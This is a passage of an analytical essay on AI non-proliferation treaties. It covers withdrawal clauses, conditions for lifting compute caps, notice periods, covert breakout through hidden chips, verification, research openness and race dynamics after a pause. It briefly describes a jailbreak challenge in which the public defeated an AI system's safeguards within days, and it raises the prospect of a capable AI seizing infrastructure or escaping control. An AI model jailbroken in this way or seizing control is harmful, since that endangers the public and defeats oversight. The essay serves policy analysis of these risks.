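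The two years of notice were meant to leave time for a new bargain. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito assured Washington that Japan had no intention of enlarging its navy and wanted a fairer treaty. He added that Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly and that none had agreed. In *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, Hull (1934) accepted that any nation may decline to renew a treaty, and offered to negotiate while this one was still in force. The powers did negotiate, but the Japanese delegates walked out in January 1936 because the others refused Japan parity, so more notice would probably not have helped.

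The ABM withdrawal itself caused more of what followed. The United States wanted missile defences that the treaty prohibited, and George W. Bush argued that the treaty stopped his government from protecting Americans against terrorists and rogue states. Russia dropped START II the day after the withdrawal took effect. Still, the two governments had signed a new treaty on offensive weapons three weeks earlier, so a major power's exit doesn't have to end all cooperation.

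North Korea began its nuclear programme before it withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. International inspectors were already demanding access to investigate undeclared plutonium when the country first gave notice of withdrawal. Scher and colleagues write that North Korea left to continue its proliferation, and that sanctions didn't stop it.

It is too early to say what the end of New START will cause. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. Six months later, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Russia had offered to keep the warhead limits for another year and says it got no reply, Tuổi Trẻ reported in October (*Nga cảnh báo thế giới bước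 vào thời kỳ nguy hiểm*). The United States wants any new treaty to include China. Trump, Putin and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*), but this statement of intent doesn't restore a limit on warheads.

Four cases are too few to establish much, but in three of them the members had fallen out or one had come under suspicion before the legal exit. An AI treaty would probably follow the same pattern, though its end would take effect faster. Navies needed years to build new ships, whereas a developer with a large data centre already running could start a previously forbidden training run the day the limits ended.

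### Finke's search for a planned ending

Finke looked at eight agreements on weapons and the environment and found that none defines when it would end because it had achieved its purpose. They mostly deal with states that want to leave before then. An AI treaty with relaxation conditions would therefore have little precedent.

He assumes a cap on training compute, like the MIRI treaty's, which members raise in steps as they meet each condition. A high enough cap amounts to no cap. In his scenario, the NATO countries and China have signed, some weaker states have stayed outside, and no member can switch off another's chips. He judges possible conditions by four criteria:

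- **Accuracy** is how well the condition tracks the real danger, even when companies with money at stake are trying to satisfy it on paper.
- **Verifiability** is whether all members can tell that someone has met it.
- **Preservation of sovereignty** is how much freedom a member keeps to act on its own judgement.
- **Precedent** is whether something similar has worked in earlier treaties.

Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order assumes governments that take AI about as seriously as they took nuclear war in the 1960s, which is a large assumption. He rates seven options, one of which is to have no condition at all:

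| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| No incidents involving AI | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| A set end date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
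| Conditions specified later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

If the agreement sets no condition for ending its limits, they stay until all the members agree to lift them, which might be long after the danger has passed. A time limit is easy to check, but it expires whether or not AI is safe. An extraordinary-events clause works badly because a state can invoke it for reasons unrelated to safety, and others may dispute those reasons.

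The rating for incidents looks generous. As Finke himself says, a few years without incidents among capped systems don't show that far stronger systems would be safe. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause an incident on purpose. A global project would let members balance progress against safety without competing, but they would have to create a body that might become more powerful than some of them. If the condition required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the cap in force by refusing.

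Preparedness covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with cyberattacks or mass unemployment. It is the only option rated high for accuracy, but nobody knows how to measure it well enough to write it into a treaty.

Finke proposes imposing limits at once and specifying the conditions for lifting them later. He adapts the idea from the ozone treaties, in which a 1985 convention committed states mainly to research and the Montreal Protocol set binding limits two years later. He puts the limits first because AI moves too fast to leave them until later.

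He recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, members would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxation, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If they couldn't agree on the conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it terminate. A member could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

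### Where the four months come from

Finke bases the length of the notice period on a hypothetical race with a country that never signed the treaty. If such a country, starting well behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and begins building a data centre for them, the members should be able to free themselves from the cap in time to stay ahead.

He assumes that the cap is roughly what a single American data centre contributes to a current frontier training run. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale centre is 12 months, but developers have completed one frontier facility in about four. A member that gives four months' notice when construction starts would then be free of the agreement at about the time the outsider can begin training. Four months is short for a treaty notice period, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study that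 Finke cites.

The calculation has no margin for delay, so if intelligence agencies need six weeks to confirm what the outsider is building, the outsider starts six weeks before the member is free to. Finke notes that construction times may also fall, but that members with good chip monitoring might detect the outsider's effort much earlier.

The result depends even more on where the cap is. At the H100 speed assumed earlier, 100 of those chips would reach the MIRI treaty's ceiling of $10^{24}$ FLOP in just under four months. They would have cost about $3 million in 2025 and would not need a new data centre. With a cap that low, members can't base the notice period on an outsider's construction schedule. They would worry instead about how far above the cap the outsider could go.

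A notice period also has to protect the members who stay. A large member that leaves already has its data centres, so the others have four months to respond, negotiate or give notice themselves. Scher and colleagues, whose draft requires 12 months, worry that once one country withdraws to race, others might follow. Four months is better when the threat comes from outside the treaty, and 12 months is better when it comes from the departing member. A treaty could allow four months for a member that shows evidence of a dangerous outsider and require a year from everyone else, but the members would then argue about the evidence.

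### What an expiry date does to incentives

Finke warns that AI developers who are confident the agreement won't be renewed could spend its last years preparing for the restart. Under a cap on training, they could still lawfully secure electricity, buy chips and collect data. They could also lobby governments over the renewal, since everyone would know when the decision was due. These preparations would build up an overhang, making the restart faster than if the agreement had ended unexpectedly.

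States did something like this in the 1930s. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's history, Roosevelt's build-up stayed within the treaty limits but would also leave the navy better able to carry out its Pacific war plans if Japan abandoned the treaty.

An expiry date also weakens the threat that makes members comply. Take the illustrative prisoner's dilemma again, in which each member gets 3 a year if both comply and 1 if both race, a cheater gets 5 in its first year, and the discount factor is 0.9. In the treaty's final year, let $r$ be the chance that the members renew it for good. Complying is worth 3 now, plus 27 if they renew and 9 if they don't. Cheating is worth 5 now and 9 afterwards. A member complies when

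$$3 + 27r + 9(1-r) \ge 14$$

which holds when $r$ is at least 1/9, or about 11%. So an expiry date does little harm if renewal is a real possibility. If renewal is impossible, members have nothing to lose by cheating in the last year. Since everyone can see this coming, the threat fails in the year before as well, and by the same reasoning in every earlier year.

The margin shrinks if a cheater might win permanently. With a 10% chance of a permanent victory worth 100, cheating is worth 23.1, and members need a 62% chance of renewal to keep complying. Finke's two-year extension could therefore do harm if members treated the seventh year as final. An extension without a fixed end would give them more reason to keep complying.

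New START had the same structure, with a fixed term and a single extension. Once the two countries had used that extension, they needed a new agreement to keep the limits, and they didn't make one. Under Finke's plan, the limits also end if the members can't agree to renew them, so any member whose consent is required can end them by refusing. If unanimity looks too unlikely, he suggests letting a designated subset of members decide.

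The MIRI treaty has the opposite default. Amendments to its main text need consensus on the Executive Council, so the limits stay if the United States and China disagree. Either power could then keep the cap in place for as long as it liked, perhaps because the cap held its rival back. If the other power came to think AI was safe, it could escape the limits only by leaving or cheating. But someone who expects premature superintelligence to be a catastrophe should still prefer this default, because lifting a cap too late is a much smaller mistake than lifting it too soon.

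### Whether a way out makes a treaty stronger

A withdrawal clause should make an agreement easier to join. Governments may change their minds about AI more quickly than about most things, and Finke argues that they will prefer an agreement with a plausible way out. He adds that a member with too little freedom is more likely to violate the agreement, particularly when nobody can shut down its chips.

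Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, gives a reason to expect such changes of mind. He argues that governments will wake up to AI several times, each time shifting their priorities and reopening old bargains. The EU's AI Act started as technical regulation of a minor issue, and nearly failed once AI became politically important. Leicht is writing about negotiations, and he concludes that states will manage only narrow deals in response to crises. But the same shifts would continue after a treaty was in force, so a government might be bound by a bargain its predecessor made when AI looked like a different problem.

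The record doesn't clearly show whether the clause also makes leaving more likely. About 190 states belong to the NPT, and only North Korea has ever withdrawn. No state has used the exit clauses of the Biological Weapons Convention or the ozone treaties. But most members had little wish to do what these treaties prohibit. Agreements that restrain a few great powers, such as the naval treaty, the ABM Treaty and New START, have a worse record. The United States also left the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, citing Russian violations. An AI treaty built around the United States and China would look more like these agreements, and it isn't clear that a stricter clause would have kept the member in any of them.

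A country can also leave temporarily. The United States withdrew from the Paris Agreement on climate change, rejoined soon afterwards, and later gave notice of withdrawal again. A temporary exit is workable for emissions because a country can cut them after it returns. But a country that left an AI treaty for a year might come back with a model far above the cap, and the other members would have to decide whether it could keep the model.

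Finke would leave the exit clause out if no outsider could reach the frontier. He points to the relative success of the naval treaty, which nobody could leave before the end of 1936. That treaty did, however, let a power whose security had suffered from changed circumstances call all the members to a conference to reconsider the terms. An AI treaty could use a similar rule for an outsider's breakthrough, requiring members to discuss changing the cap together before any of them could abandon it.

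### Who decides that AI is safe enough

One option is to require a council of experts to approve any increase in the cap. Finke sees problems with asking the council for an overall verdict. It might care most about rogue AI while a government cares about jobs, or a government might be willing to take more risk than the experts. States that expect to be overruled may not join. He therefore suggests that the new organisation propose conditions and the members approve them.

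Narrower tests would leave less to argue about, but a system can pass them and still be unsafe. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of a protected AI system without finding a method that worked on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. A treaty that had used the first result as its condition would have raised the cap because of a defence that soon failed.

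Companies would also work hard to pass whatever test the treaty named, and might do so without making their systems much safer. Finke's other examples are mathematical proofs that a system meets its safety requirements and a complete account of the concepts a model uses to produce its outputs. These would be harder to fake, but many developers treat the first as unachievable, and researchers haven't agreed on how to measure the second.

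Scher and colleagues suggest broader conditions. They want alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend, to have a record of solving problems over several years and an established consensus that its methods work. They also want strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious, globally monitored AI project. World leaders might add requirements on unemployment or the concentration of power. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the Executive Council would still have to decide whether each condition had been met.

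Even a good test is limited because researchers working under a cap can study only the systems it allows, so a long record of success with weak models is only indirect evidence about strong ones. This is a good reason to raise the cap in small steps, as Finke and Plan A both propose. But a step that turns out badly will be hard to reverse because the new models will already exist.

Members may also lose control of the pace of relaxation without a vote. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a fixed cap would be about 240 times looser in effect after Finke's five years and about 2,200 times looser after seven. Progress would probably be slower under a cap, since researchers need compute to test ideas, but any relaxation schedule has to allow for it. The MIRI treaty would ban much of this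 research and have its technical body test new models to see whether the thresholds need changing. It also calls for a review conference every three years. The naval treaty provided for one after eight years to consider technical developments, which would be far too slow for AI.

### Leaving the MIRI treaty

The MIRI draft has a standard extraordinary-events withdrawal clause but attaches very unusual obligations to it. During the 12 months' notice, the departing state must help the other members certify that it will be unable to train or run dangerous AI. It must place its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment under control approved by the Executive Council, or make them permanently inoperable. After it leaves, the remaining members may still act against it if there is credible evidence that it is working on superintelligence, and they may use military force as a last resort.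 Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these measures go beyond what they could readily find in earlier withdrawal clauses.

A government would most likely leave because it wanted to build frontier AI, but the draft requires it to give up the means of doing so first. A state determined to race would therefore have no reason to follow the withdrawal procedure and would break the treaty instead, secretly or openly. The procedure is more useful to a state that leaves for another reason, such as objections to inspectors at its military sites, because it lets that state show the others that it isn't a threat.

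It is hard to imagine either leading power complying. If the United States left while the council still had only its first two members, China alone would approve where the American chips went. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice, and list stronger ones that wouldn't depend on the leaver's cooperation. Washington and Beijing could install kill switches in each other's chip clusters, require regular approval from several states to keep new chips running, or put important data centres in third countries that could seize them. Each would make leaving harder, but a government would have to accept that vulnerability when it joined. Under Finke's terms, it could leave after four months and keep all its chips.

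## Secret breakout by a member or an outsider

A state that withdraws lawfully gives the others months to react. If it cheats in secret, they have only the time between discovering the project and its success. That may be years or no time, depending on how long the breakout takes and how soon they discover it.

### What sets the breakout time

A secret project needs chips that the inspectors don't know about. With more chips, it can train larger models, test more ideas and run more copies of any AI that helps with the research. Efficient algorithms let it do more with each chip. The project also needs capable researchers, who are scarce and might reveal it. It will finish sooner if it starts from a strong model.

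These inputs determine the breakout time. The regime is safe only while

$$T_{\text{breakout}} > T_{\text{detection}} + T_{\text{response}}$$

Suppose a breakout takes three years, inspectors need two years to find it, and governments need six months to agree on a response and carry it out. The governments then finish with six months to spare. If better algorithms halve the breakout time and inspectors still need two years, the breakout succeeds six months before they find it.

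Negotiators designed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to keep the country at least one year from a bomb, a margin known as breakout time. A proposal from September 2026 applies the idea to AI but recommends two to three years, because AI progress is harder to predict and a planned three years might turn out to be one. Unlike enriched uranium, the AI a developer has already built can also speed up the remaining work. A ceiling on AI development set just below the dangerous level could therefore be much too high, even if every model it permits is harmless.

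For this reason the proposal's author would go further than a freeze and destroy the weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) of the strongest existing systems, such as OpenAI's GPT-6. The gain would be limited because, by the author's estimate, the models that anyone can download are only six to eight months behind the leaders, and nobody can recall the copies people already have.

Plan A's deal begins about a year before AI can automate coding, and the AI Futures Project considers secret breakouts much more worrying if the deal begins after that.

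### How many chips could stay hidden

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A's text but isn't a credited co-author, explains in *Introducing Plan A* how the plan would track AI chips. The United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new chips. Most existing chips sit in data centres the size of small cities, and sales records would lead inspectors to most of the others. Both countries would then move their chips to licensed sites, where each country's auditors could monitor how the other used its chips. The monitoring equipment should take a year or two to develop. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project expects this system to track down 98.5% of existing chips.

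Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, similarly report that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that states could declare, and that the monitoring hardware would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new one.

It is less clear what the missing 1.5% is a share of, because Alexander applies it both to all existing chips and to China's alone. The AI Futures Project gives an 80% interval of 0.1% to 1.4% for the share of the world's AI compute that China could acquire without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. This assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both China's diversion and the United States' execution of Plan A's policies are competent. A loss of 1.5% of the world's chips would therefore be slightly above the top of that range. In the scenario, the world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s at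 the start of 2029, and in the branch where China cheats, its secret project has around 500,000 of them, or 0.25%.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute, which implies a total of around two million. The smuggled stock was probably more than 20 times as large as 1.5% of that total (30,000), and larger than the secret project in Plan A.

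The smuggling counts against the view that chips are easy to track, but it doesn't directly test Plan A. The smugglers had to evade American officials who had no right to inspect Chinese data centres. Under the deal, inspectors could visit those data centres and count the chips. Their difficulty would come at the start, when China would have to declare many chips it was never supposed to have, and inspectors couldn't use American records to check whether the declaration was complete.

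Inspectors can learn a lot about the sites a state declares. The United Nations (2025) lists claims that verification might support, including the properties of a training run, the safety tests a developer applied and how people use the finished model. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, even under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions, states could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years with serious effort. One of its schemes relies on special-purpose hardware that would first have to be built and installed.

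Monitoring declared sites cannot prove that there are no undeclared ones. If inspectors find 1% fewer chips than the factories made, the cause might be fraud, broken chips or bad bookkeeping. The AI Futures Project allows for this by estimating how much China could hide without leaving *unambiguous* evidence. A project of that size might still leave many ambiguous clues, and a leader would have to decide whether to act on them. In the stag hunt described earlier, such suspicion could end the treaty even if nobody had cheated.

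### What a hidden project could do

Alexander reports that a project with 1.5% of the compute would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive strategic advantage. The AI Futures Project's basic reason is that progress depends on compute, and the cheater would have very little. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents in the scenario go to AI research, so a project with 500,000 would have 1/200 of the open effort's research compute.

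A simple calculation shows how much the decade depends on algorithms. A project with 1.5% of the pre-deal stock needs its chips to become $1/0.015 \approx 67$ times as productive to match what the whole stock could do when the deal began. If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor $g$ each year, this takes

$$T = \frac{\ln 67}{\ln g}$$

years. The table repeats the calculation for other hidden shares.

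| Hidden share of pre-deal stock | Efficiency gain needed | Years at 1.5× a year | Years at 3× a year | Years at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 400× | 14.8 | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| 1.5% | 67× | 10.4 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| 5% | 20× | 7.4 | 2.7 | 1.7 |

The estimate of more than a decade fits the column for 1.5× a year. At the 3× rate that Scher and colleagues cite, the same project would match the old stock in under four years. Better inspections help little by comparison. At 3× a year, halving the hidden stock delays the project by less than eight months, because better algorithms make up the difference in that time.

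However, a project that matched the world's old stock might still be years away from a dangerous capability, since that whole stock hadn't produced a superintelligence when the deal began. The calculation also leaves out several things that would change the answer, some of which would slow the project. Its chips would wear out and be hard to replace. Most importantly, a small project can't run many experiments, so its efficiency gains would depend heavily on discoveries made by others, which Plan A tries to slow down.

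Other omitted factors would make the project faster. No single training run uses all the world's chips. At the speed assumed earlier, 500,000 H100s could perform the MIRI treaty's $10^{24}$ operations in about 33 minutes, so a hidden project could rebuild many older models almost immediately. Comparing the project's chips with the world's whole stock makes sense only for an intelligence explosion, which would need chips to run experiments and huge numbers of AI researchers as well as to train models.

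A long breakout also gives inspectors more chances to find the project. If they have a 30% chance each year, independent of earlier years, the probability that it stays hidden is 44% over 2.3 years, 26% over 3.8 years, and about 2% over 10.4 years. The AI Futures Project thinks a covert project of the size in its scenario would very likely be found, though it is less sure of this than that the project would progress slowly. It also expects lie detectors and better monitoring to settle the matter by 2040. The team says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

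The danger from the hidden system would depend on what everyone else has by then. In Plan A, monitored companies keep advancing, so a cheater that reaches 2029-level capabilities in the mid-2030s is still behind. Under the MIRI treaty, legal development stops, so the same cheater would be ahead of everyone. Being ahead matters mainly for gaining a decisive strategic advantage. If the fear is loss of control, a sufficiently capable system is dangerous even if others have better ones.

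Supporters of the two approaches disagree about which world a cheater could more easily conquer. One defender of Plan A suggests that 100,000 hidden chips would give little advantage in a world full of advanced AI, but might give a lot in a world that had dismantled its chip industry. A commenter replies that the world under Plan A would be full of data centres, robots and drones that a smarter AI might seize. Without them, the cheater would have to build its own, and other states would probably notice. Both arguments seem sound, though they concern different stages of a breakout. Abundant compute makes it harder to get ahead secretly, but it also gives anyone who does get ahead more to take over.

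### How the limits wear out

The hidden project in the table becomes more dangerous every year, even though it never adds a chip. The same is true of anyone else with a small amount of hardware.

Suppose a dangerous system would need 100,000 H100s today. The MIRI treaty lets anyone hold 16 without monitoring, which is 6,250 times fewer. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, 16 chips will be enough in about eight years. At 1.5× a year it would take about 22 years, and at 6× it would take about five. Better chips would shorten these times. Members could keep lowering the limit, but they would then have to inspect universities and eventually homes.

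Alexander thinks trustless deals, which work even if each side expects the other to cheat, become impossible once academic-grade hardware is enough for a secret breakout. He expects this to take decades and wants the regime to have served its purpose by then. That timeline is plausible if algorithmic progress is slow, but at the threefold rate such deals could become impossible within a decade.

The right rate for this calculation is hard to determine, partly because catching up differs from advancing the frontier. Reaching a capability is often much cheaper once somebody else has demonstrated it. A follower knows that it can be done, and can train its own system on the leader's outputs (distillation). A hidden project would have these advantages at first, but would have nobody left to copy once it passed the legal ceiling.

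Small projects may also benefit less from algorithmic progress than the average rate implies. Some improvements work only at large scale, and others, such as big libraries of training tasks, don't spread as easily as an idea in a paper. One participant in the discussion of Plan A guesses that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is right, someone with 16 chips would progress much more slowly than the example suggests.

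Small hardware is currently far from enough to train a frontier model. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful training run spread over separate locations has reached about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and even that run used specialised AI chips. The article also cites a Plan A estimate that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which is more than any government could use in secret.

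But these figures depend on dangerous AI coming from methods like today's. Steven Byrnes, a researcher quoted by one of the plan's critics, expects a new paradigm to emerge from experiments with toy models, after which, he thinks, tens of thousands of actors worldwide could train a superintelligence. Another commenter worries that a hidden project could develop an architecture closer to the human brain and scale it up. Plan A's supporters reply that sudden improvements of this kind, using far less compute than frontier models, have been rare, and that nothing in the plan would make them more common. Past progress does favour gradual change, but that is weak reassurance for a treaty meant to last decades, since a single exception would make chip counts nearly useless.

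### What outsiders can do

A state that never joined doesn't have to hide anything from inspectors, because it never promised to admit them. Alexander nevertheless considers the participation of countries other than the United States and China a nice gesture rather than a necessity. He thinks none of them could do much with AI on its own. They would join as observers with little real say, and in return would get access to AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. Rodriguez and Cox describe a somewhat broader deal, which would include every country with a major AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain.

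Control of the chip supply chain is the strongest reason to think a small membership could work. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. It builds roughly 60 a year, which cost $200 million to $400 million each, and depends on a single German supplier for the optics. A treaty that includes the Netherlands, Germany and Taiwan can make it very hard for an outsider to build up a modern stock of chips. It would be much less effective against an outsider that already had the chips or could buy smuggled ones, and would become less effective as dangerous training came to need fewer chips.

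An outsider can also undo the regime without building anything dangerous itself. If researchers in a non-member state publish a much more efficient algorithm, or somebody releases the weights of a model above the agreed ceiling, every hidden project can use it the next day. Everyone then starts further ahead, so a breakout takes less time for members and outsiders alike.

Under the September 2026 proposal, members would respond by tightening the limits. If somebody leaked a method that made training 20% more efficient, the governing authority might order the destruction of the strongest permitted model and return to the previous ceiling. If an outsider released a powerful model, the authority would reduce the number of chips that anyone may hold. This would restore some of the lost breakout time, but honest members would face tighter limits because of what an outsider had done. After several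 such rounds, a member might reasonably prefer to leave. The response also works only while the limits can be tightened further. An outsider that releases one idea a year could push them down faster than governments would accept.

### Publish the algorithms or restrict them

Plan A recommends what the AI Futures Project calls total research transparency, which seems odd if knowledge shortens the breakout time. Code, experiments and algorithms from frontier laboratories would become public almost immediately, but model weights and some training data would stay inside the guarded data centres.

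Letting outsiders judge whether systems are safe is only one of the project's reasons for openness. With many people looking through the logs, a member would find it harder to disguise a forbidden training run at a monitored site. A company would also have less reason to look for a dangerous new method if its rivals would see it immediately. The project accepts that hidden projects would see the method too, but considers poor regulation a bigger danger than hidden projects.

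It also argues that secrecy probably wouldn't work. It very roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to hidden projects under total transparency. If researchers worked inside a secure area and released only redacted reports, 47% would still leak, mostly because people would remember what they learned when they went home. Cutting the leak to 14% would require keeping researchers and auditors on site and stopping them from sending any information out.

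We can combine these estimates with the earlier example. Suppose a hidden project has 1.5% of the chips and makes no discoveries of its own. If a fraction $f$ of the progress leaks, the project's yearly gain is $g^f$ instead of $g$. It would then need the following time to match the pre-deal stock.

| Policy | Share leaked | Years if open research gains 3× a year | Years if it gains 1.5× a year |
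|---|---|---|---|
| Total transparency | 67% | 5.7 | 15 |
| Redacted reports | 47% | 8.1 | 22 |
| Researchers confined to the site | 14% | 27 | 74 |

The AI Futures Project's strategy is to slow discovery to 1.5× a year and publish everything, which delays the hidden project longer than redacting fast research does. It wants most improvement to come from larger training runs, because a cheater can't copy a data centre the way it can copy an algorithm. In the table, confinement delays the hidden project even longer, but the AI Futures Project thinks security that tight is extremely difficult, and few good researchers would agree to live under it.

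The plan's critics doubt that research will slow down while scientists can still talk freely. One critic wants to limit advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearances and make spreading it a crime, and cites American restrictions on radar and nuclear weapons research as evidence that such controls can last. Chinese officials and scientists would always be present in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones, so that neither government suspected the other of using secrecy to get ahead. The MIRI treaty's research ban goes further in one respect, since it would stop the dangerous work instead of confining it to a trusted group.

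Another participant found a serious problem with shared secrecy. If a very efficient algorithm turned up, both governments would know it, and each could run it in secret. The deal would then hold only if both were too afraid of losing control to use it. The critic conceded that this would be very bad news, and put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95% even if Washington and Beijing kept the algorithm to themselves. In this view, the main benefit of restricting research is to delay the discovery.

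Both sides want fewer dangerous discoveries, but they disagree about whether controlling the data centres is enough to prevent them. If important advances need large experiments, Plan A's auditors will see most of them coming, and members can ban a line of research before it produces much worth stealing. Publication then does limited harm and helps the regime run better. If the advances come from a few people with modest hardware, auditors monitoring data centres will miss them, and publication will give the results to every hidden project at once. A research ban would be more useful in that case, but also hardest to verify, because the work would need hardly any chips.

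## A renewed open race after a pause

If one member of a regime exposes another's hidden project, or the treaty expires with nothing to replace it, all the members may openly drop the limits and build as fast as they can. They would then be racing, as they would have been without a regime. But the years under the regime will have changed how many of them can compete, how many chips they own and how far apart they are. The second race could therefore be much more dangerous than the one the regime postponed, or somewhat safer.

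### How a race lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models why competitors neglect safety. In the model, $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability $c$ between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of how careful the other teams were.

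Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. A team with $e = 0$ doesn't care who wins, while one with $e = 1$ thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. They all choose the same $s$, and each has a $1/n$ chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning in place of a rival is worth $se$, so the team gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$. But it would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by $\varepsilon$, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

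$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them grows. A larger $\mu$ increases safety, because differences in capability then decide the race and skipping precautions gains little. When $\mu$ is close to zero, no team takes any precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With $\mu = 2$, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

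| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, $e = 1$ | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, $e = 1$ | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, $e = 0.5$ | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, $e = 0.5$ | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Ignorance of capabilities is always safest in this model, which surprised its authors. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team wins, and its safety depends only on its lead over the second team. If the lead is $\Delta$, the winner chooses $s = \Delta/e$, up to a maximum of 1. A leader with a close rival therefore takes few precautions.

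Adding teams can lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, only the weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team rarely beats many others. With $\mu = 5$ and $e = 0.5$, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five.

A race that follows a failed pause would probably be worse on several of these counts. More teams could compete, and members who suspected each other of cheating would feel more enmity. After years of inspections and shared research, the members would also know a good deal about each other's capabilities.

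But the pause could also have reduced the risk. If researchers used it to make precautions quicker, skipping them would save less time, which in the model is like raising $\mu$. With public capabilities and $e = 1$, five teams at $\mu = 5$ have a 39% chance of disaster, slightly lower than the chance for two teams at $\mu = 2$. So even if the number of competitors more than doubled during the pause, the race could be no more dangerous than before, provided the safety research went well.

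These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that the teams choose once and can't negotiate afterwards, and it leaves out how fast AI improves once the race begins.

### Why the second race could be faster

In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026), Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought is mainly concerned about speed. Plan A holds back software from about 2030, just before an intelligence explosion could begin, but lets compute keep growing. Davidson compares the growing stock of chips to wood in a city that halts a fire outside its gates and then fills its streets with wooden structures for studying the fire.

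According to the Plan A supplement that Davidson quotes, the stock of compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (roughly fivefold) a year from 2030 to 2033. Growth then slows to between 0.1 and 0.3 orders of magnitude a year from 2034 to 2040. Three years at 0.7 make 2.1 orders of magnitude, or about 100-fold growth by the start of 2033. One more year at 0.7 and six at 0.2 add 1.9, which is about another 100-fold by 2040, for a total of about 10,000-fold.

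Davidson then takes the AI Futures Project to estimate that each tenfold rise in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If compute has grown by a factor $G$, the speed-up is

$$5^{\log_{10} G}$$

For a collapse in 2033, $G$ is 100 and the explosion is 25 times faster. For a collapse in 2040, $G$ is 10,000 and the explosion is 625 times faster, which Davidson rounds to 600. An explosion that would have lasted a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

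Chips matter this much because researchers, human or artificial, need compute to test their ideas, as Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* notes when summarising a sceptical argument. Under the deal, most of the new chips would be used for work other than research, but their owners could quickly switch them to research after a collapse.

A stock of unused algorithms would also build up, because companies would keep publishing new ones and the Consortium, the deal's joint authority, would ban those it judged too dangerous to use. A defector could adopt all the banned algorithms almost immediately. Everyone else could do the same once the race was open, so the banned algorithms would speed up the whole race more than they would help any one competitor, except the one that started first.

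Davidson also expects more and more companies and countries to acquire the chips and software for a dangerously fast explosion during the 2030s. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A similarly worried that the world would go from one company that might create superintelligence to dozens. Another commenter thought that governments could regulate two leading laboratories much more easily than a dozen on three continents. This increase in competitors corresponds to the change from two teams to five in the racing model, though it may be larger.

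A faster explosion also makes a short head start more valuable. If the explosion takes a year, a rival that starts six months late begins when the leader is halfway through, but if it takes two weeks, starting one week late has the same effect. Davidson fears that a single secret project could have superintelligence within a week, and that members worried about this would be tempted to start first. In the stag hunt described earlier, members defect once they think the other side is likely enough to be cheating. Growing stocks of chips would lower that threshold even if nobody's intentions had changed.

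### How reliable the speed estimates are

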